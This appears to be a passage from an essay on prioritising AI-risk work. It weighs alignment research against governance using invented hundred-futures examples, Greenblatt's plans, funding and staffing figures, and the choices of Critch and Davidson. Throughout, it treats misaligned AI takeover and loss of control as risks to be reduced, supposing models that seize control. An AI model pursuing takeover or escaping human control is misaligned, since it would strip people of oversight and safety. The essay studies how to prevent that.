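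Suppose a company can safely release a suspect model only if someone has found a way to repair it and the company has time to do so. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of being met, so the chance of a safe release is 25%. If research raises the chance of finding a repair to 75%, the chance of a safe release rises to 37.5%, a gain of 12.5 points. If a treaty then raises the chance of having enough time to 75%, the chance of a safe release rises to about 56%, a gain of nearly 19 points. Without the research, the treaty would have added only 12.5 points. The research therefore makes the treaty more valuable here, whereas it made the treaty less valuable in the hundred-futures example.

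Greenblatt's Plan A fits this pattern, since it combines ten years of lead time with heavy investment in safety. So does a decision Anthropic made in autumn 2026. Stanton reports that the company moved the training of its next model from November to January so that its staff could improve security and alignment. The delay was a governance decision, but its value depends on how much progress the engineers made on that work by January.

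Governance and research might be substitutes in futures where a well-understood repair needs only a little time, and complements in futures where the repair doesn't exist yet, so a forecaster can believe in both patterns. Shares of risk don't distinguish the two cases, because the catastrophe needed both misalignment and haste in each.

### Costs and chances of success

A project that halves one cause may cost a hundred times as much as a project that halves another. If a given sum could either halve misalignment or cut structural causes by a tenth, it would prevent 32.5 catastrophes if spent on misalignment and 6.5 if spent on structural causes. Since 65 of the catastrophes needed misalignment and 30 needed misuse, reducing misuse is the better investment only if a dollar removes more than about 2.2 times as large a fraction of misuse as it would of misalignment.

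Birnbaum's measure is easier to use for small projects. With the invented frequencies used earlier, reducing the frequency of serious misuse attempts by one percentage point lowers total risk by 0.3 points. Alignment research would have to reduce the frequency of dangerous misalignment by about 2.3 points to lower total risk by the same amount.

Removal effects should also account for catastrophes that would happen later if the first were prevented. If removing misalignment entirely would save only 52 futures after counting these, halving it would save about 26.

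The calculation should also include the probability that a project gets the chance to work. Greenblatt weighed the risk under each plan together with how likely each plan is, and concluded that people should concentrate mainly on Plans C and D, which rely on the leaders and staff of AI companies. Plan A is much safer, but work on a likelier plan can reduce overall risk more. Suppose some research would lower takeover risk by ten percentage points under a plan with a 5% chance of happening. That would lower overall risk by half a point, while research that lowers takeover risk by four points under a plan with a 40% chance would lower overall risk by 1.6 points.

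Political work changes how likely each plan is. If we take Greenblatt's estimates at face value, a campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower takeover risk by 0.68 percentage points. That would be a large return for one campaign, but it could be negligible if it took thousands of people years of work.

The prospects for such campaigns can change quickly. In the United States, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have said they want to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that some Republicans might be willing to cooperate. Depending on who is right, a year of work on federal legislation could be worth about the same in 2027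 as in 2026 or much more, even though neither outcome changes the share of AI risk that is structural.

### Where staff and money go

The value of one more researcher also depends on how many there are already. By one count, organisations working on AI safety had about 600 full-time technical staff and about 500 people in governance, policy and advocacy in 2025. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the technical share fell from 75% to about 55%.

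Both totals are rough. Researchers who commented on the count said it missed much of the safety work at universities and in China. They also thought it overcounted governance staff, because some of the institutes work on AI ethics in general. A member of one institute, listed with 25 staff, guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. Some organisations appear on both lists, such as UK AISI, which is listed with 50 technical staff and 25 in governance.

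Funding figures are larger but harder to divide. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation, the biggest funder in the field, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations). According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the figure for 2025 was $351 million, slightly more than double. These totals combine alignment research, security against theft, and training for people who may go into either technical or governance work.

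Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to spend $1 billion in 2026, but elsewhere describes this as money for catastrophic risks, which may include biosecurity. Several smaller funders lean towards governance or preventing misuse. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026, supports international cooperation and governance in Asia and Europe. Macroscopic may give as much, and lists preventing misuse among its aims. Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund and finances much of its grantmaking, favours speed limits and liability laws for AI. He also favours safety controls built into computer chips, which would be technical work in support of governance.

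Another measure comes from the forum post *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions in the field began and developed. Technical safety makes up about 60% of the events it records for 2024 to 2026. Work on foundations and strategy makes up 6%, down from 67% in the years up to 2013. An event could be a single paper or something much larger, so these shares measure activity more than spending.

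The post also shows how hard it is to say what counts as safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, began as a safety topic. The number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because it became ordinary commercial practice. Companies now pay for much of the work on making models do what users want, regardless of what safety organisations do. Counts of safety staff omit most of this work, so technical effort may be further ahead of governance than 55% suggests. This doesn't show how much of the commercial work reduces the risk of a takeover.

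### How people have chosen

In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment for reasons that have little to do with each cause's share of total risk. They leave out mistakes partly because they expect standard practices, such as testing and gradual release, to greatly reduce them. Structural risks form "a much bigger category", they write, but they leave these out because each risk often needs its own solution and a developer can't easily create the norms or institutions required. They call technical work only half of the picture and want governance to prevent a race to the bottom.

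They also prefer methods that developers can add to current systems quickly, because they find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030. An approach with stronger guarantees might be better in principle but might not be ready in time. These priorities are sensible for engineers inside an AI company, but it doesn't follow that structural causes account for little of the risk, or that a government should have the same priorities.

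Andrew Critch chose differently. He thought gradual replacement accounted for more of the total risk than loss of control and had far fewer people working on it. When he explained his decision in 2024, he was spending one to one and a half days a week on the control problem and most of his effort on a company that uses AI to help patients. He hoped industries that serve people, such as healthcare, farming and education, would become strong enough to defend human interests in an economy run by machines.

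This is business work rather than alignment research or governance in the usual sense. Critch thought that people worried about AI had neglected business in favour of the other two. He also had personal reasons, including his record of anticipating problems five or more years ahead and the satisfaction of helping patients even if the larger plan failed.

Critch's choice depends on whether the work would reduce the risk, as well as on the size of the risk's share. One reader asked how people could keep protecting such industries once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that people would have to keep some power, and that industries with a commercial interest in human customers were a way to do so. Another reader expected machines to grow so much faster that anything specific to humans would soon be tiny by comparison. If that is right, Critch's work would do little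 to reduce the risk from gradual replacement, even if that accounted for most of the total.

Tom Davidson argues for working to prevent AI-enabled coups on the grounds that they matter about as much as AI takeover but receive much less attention. The lack of attention matters because work on a problem has diminishing returns. If every doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk, the value of one more dollar is proportional to the problem's importance divided by the dollars already spent on it. A problem with a tenth of the importance and a fiftieth of the funding of another would then offer five times as much value per additional dollar.

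The rule assumes that neglected problems are as easy to make progress on as popular ones, but people sometimes neglect a problem because nobody knows what to do about it. That seems a minor worry for coups, since audits and security are familiar work. The more serious complication is that human takeovers affect the risk of AI takeover, which the section "Catastrophes that forestall one another" discusses. Claims of neglect also go out of date. The number of people working in governance grew roughly fivefold in three years, and some now work on concentration of power.

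Davidson also makes a political argument that leaders who find the evidence for misalignment unconvincing might still slow AI development because they fear that a rival will use AI to seize power. That slowdown would also give engineers more time to work on alignment. But a leader with that fear might instead put allies in charge of the AI companies or race harder.

### The case for alignment first

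Some people would put alignment first because a misaligned takeover could come soonest and could not be undone. Critch himself expected most of the danger from loss of control before 2030. Amodei adds that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious use. Success with alignment might therefore lower the other risks too, which would make alignment work much more valuable than its removal effect in the hundred-futures example suggests.

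However, an obedient system helps whoever gives it orders. An advance that lets a health ministry find a vaccine also lets a sect design a disease, unless the developer has good safeguards or the system's own values make it refuse. Critch objects that obedient machines will do nothing to save humanity if the people commanding them are content to see it replaced.

His forecast also shows that the earliest danger doesn't automatically deserve the most work. Preventing only loss of control might lower his total by only about 8 points, because gradual replacement would follow in most of those futures. Preventing only gradual replacement would lower it by 50, since nothing in his forecast comes after it. For someone confident that others would deal with gradual replacement, preventing loss of control would be worth 35 points.

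Whether alignment should come first therefore depends on whether the other work can wait. A treaty may take a decade to negotiate, and Critch thought the industries he wanted to protect needed to gain from AI within about five years. Work on disease surveillance or on the rules for military AI also has to start well before anyone needs the result. If aligned AI could do such work in a few weeks, the case for waiting would be stronger.

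### When a split should change a decision

Suppose a funder can pay for either a technical project that removes 10% of misalignment or a governance project that removes 15% of structural causes. In the hundred-futures example, the technical project prevents 6.5 catastrophes and the governance project prevents 9.75, so the governance project is the better choice.

Now suppose the funder learns that the race made no difference in the 40 futures that seemed to need both misalignment and structural causes, because the models would have taken over however long the companies had waited. Misalignment alone now accounts for 60 futures, and only 25 still needed a structural cause. The technical project still prevents 6.5 catastrophes, but the governance project prevents only 3.75, so the funder should switch to the technical project. The split under the last-actor rule remains 60, 30, 10.

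Conversely, if the funder keeps the original beliefs but switches from the last-actor rule to the earliest-condition rule, misalignment's share drops from 60% to 20%, even though the funder has no new reason to move any money.

A new split is therefore a reason to reconsider when it reflects a new belief about what the catastrophes needed and the change is large compared with the uncertainty about costs. If a forecaster divides risk between two causes and moves one from 45% to 55%, the ratio between them changes by a factor of about 1.5. Few people know to within a factor of ten how much of either risk a million dollars would remove, so a change that small should rarely affect a decision. It matters even less to an engineer who would be good at monitoring research and mediocre at drafting laws.

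Large changes matter more, especially when a forecaster gives substantial weight to a danger that others have left out. Raising a danger's share from 1% to 50% multiplies the possible value of working on it by 50, which can outweigh much doubt about costs, and hardly anyone may be doing that work yet. Critch gave gradual replacement 50 points, and this influenced his career because he thought that few of the people worried about AI were taking that danger seriously.
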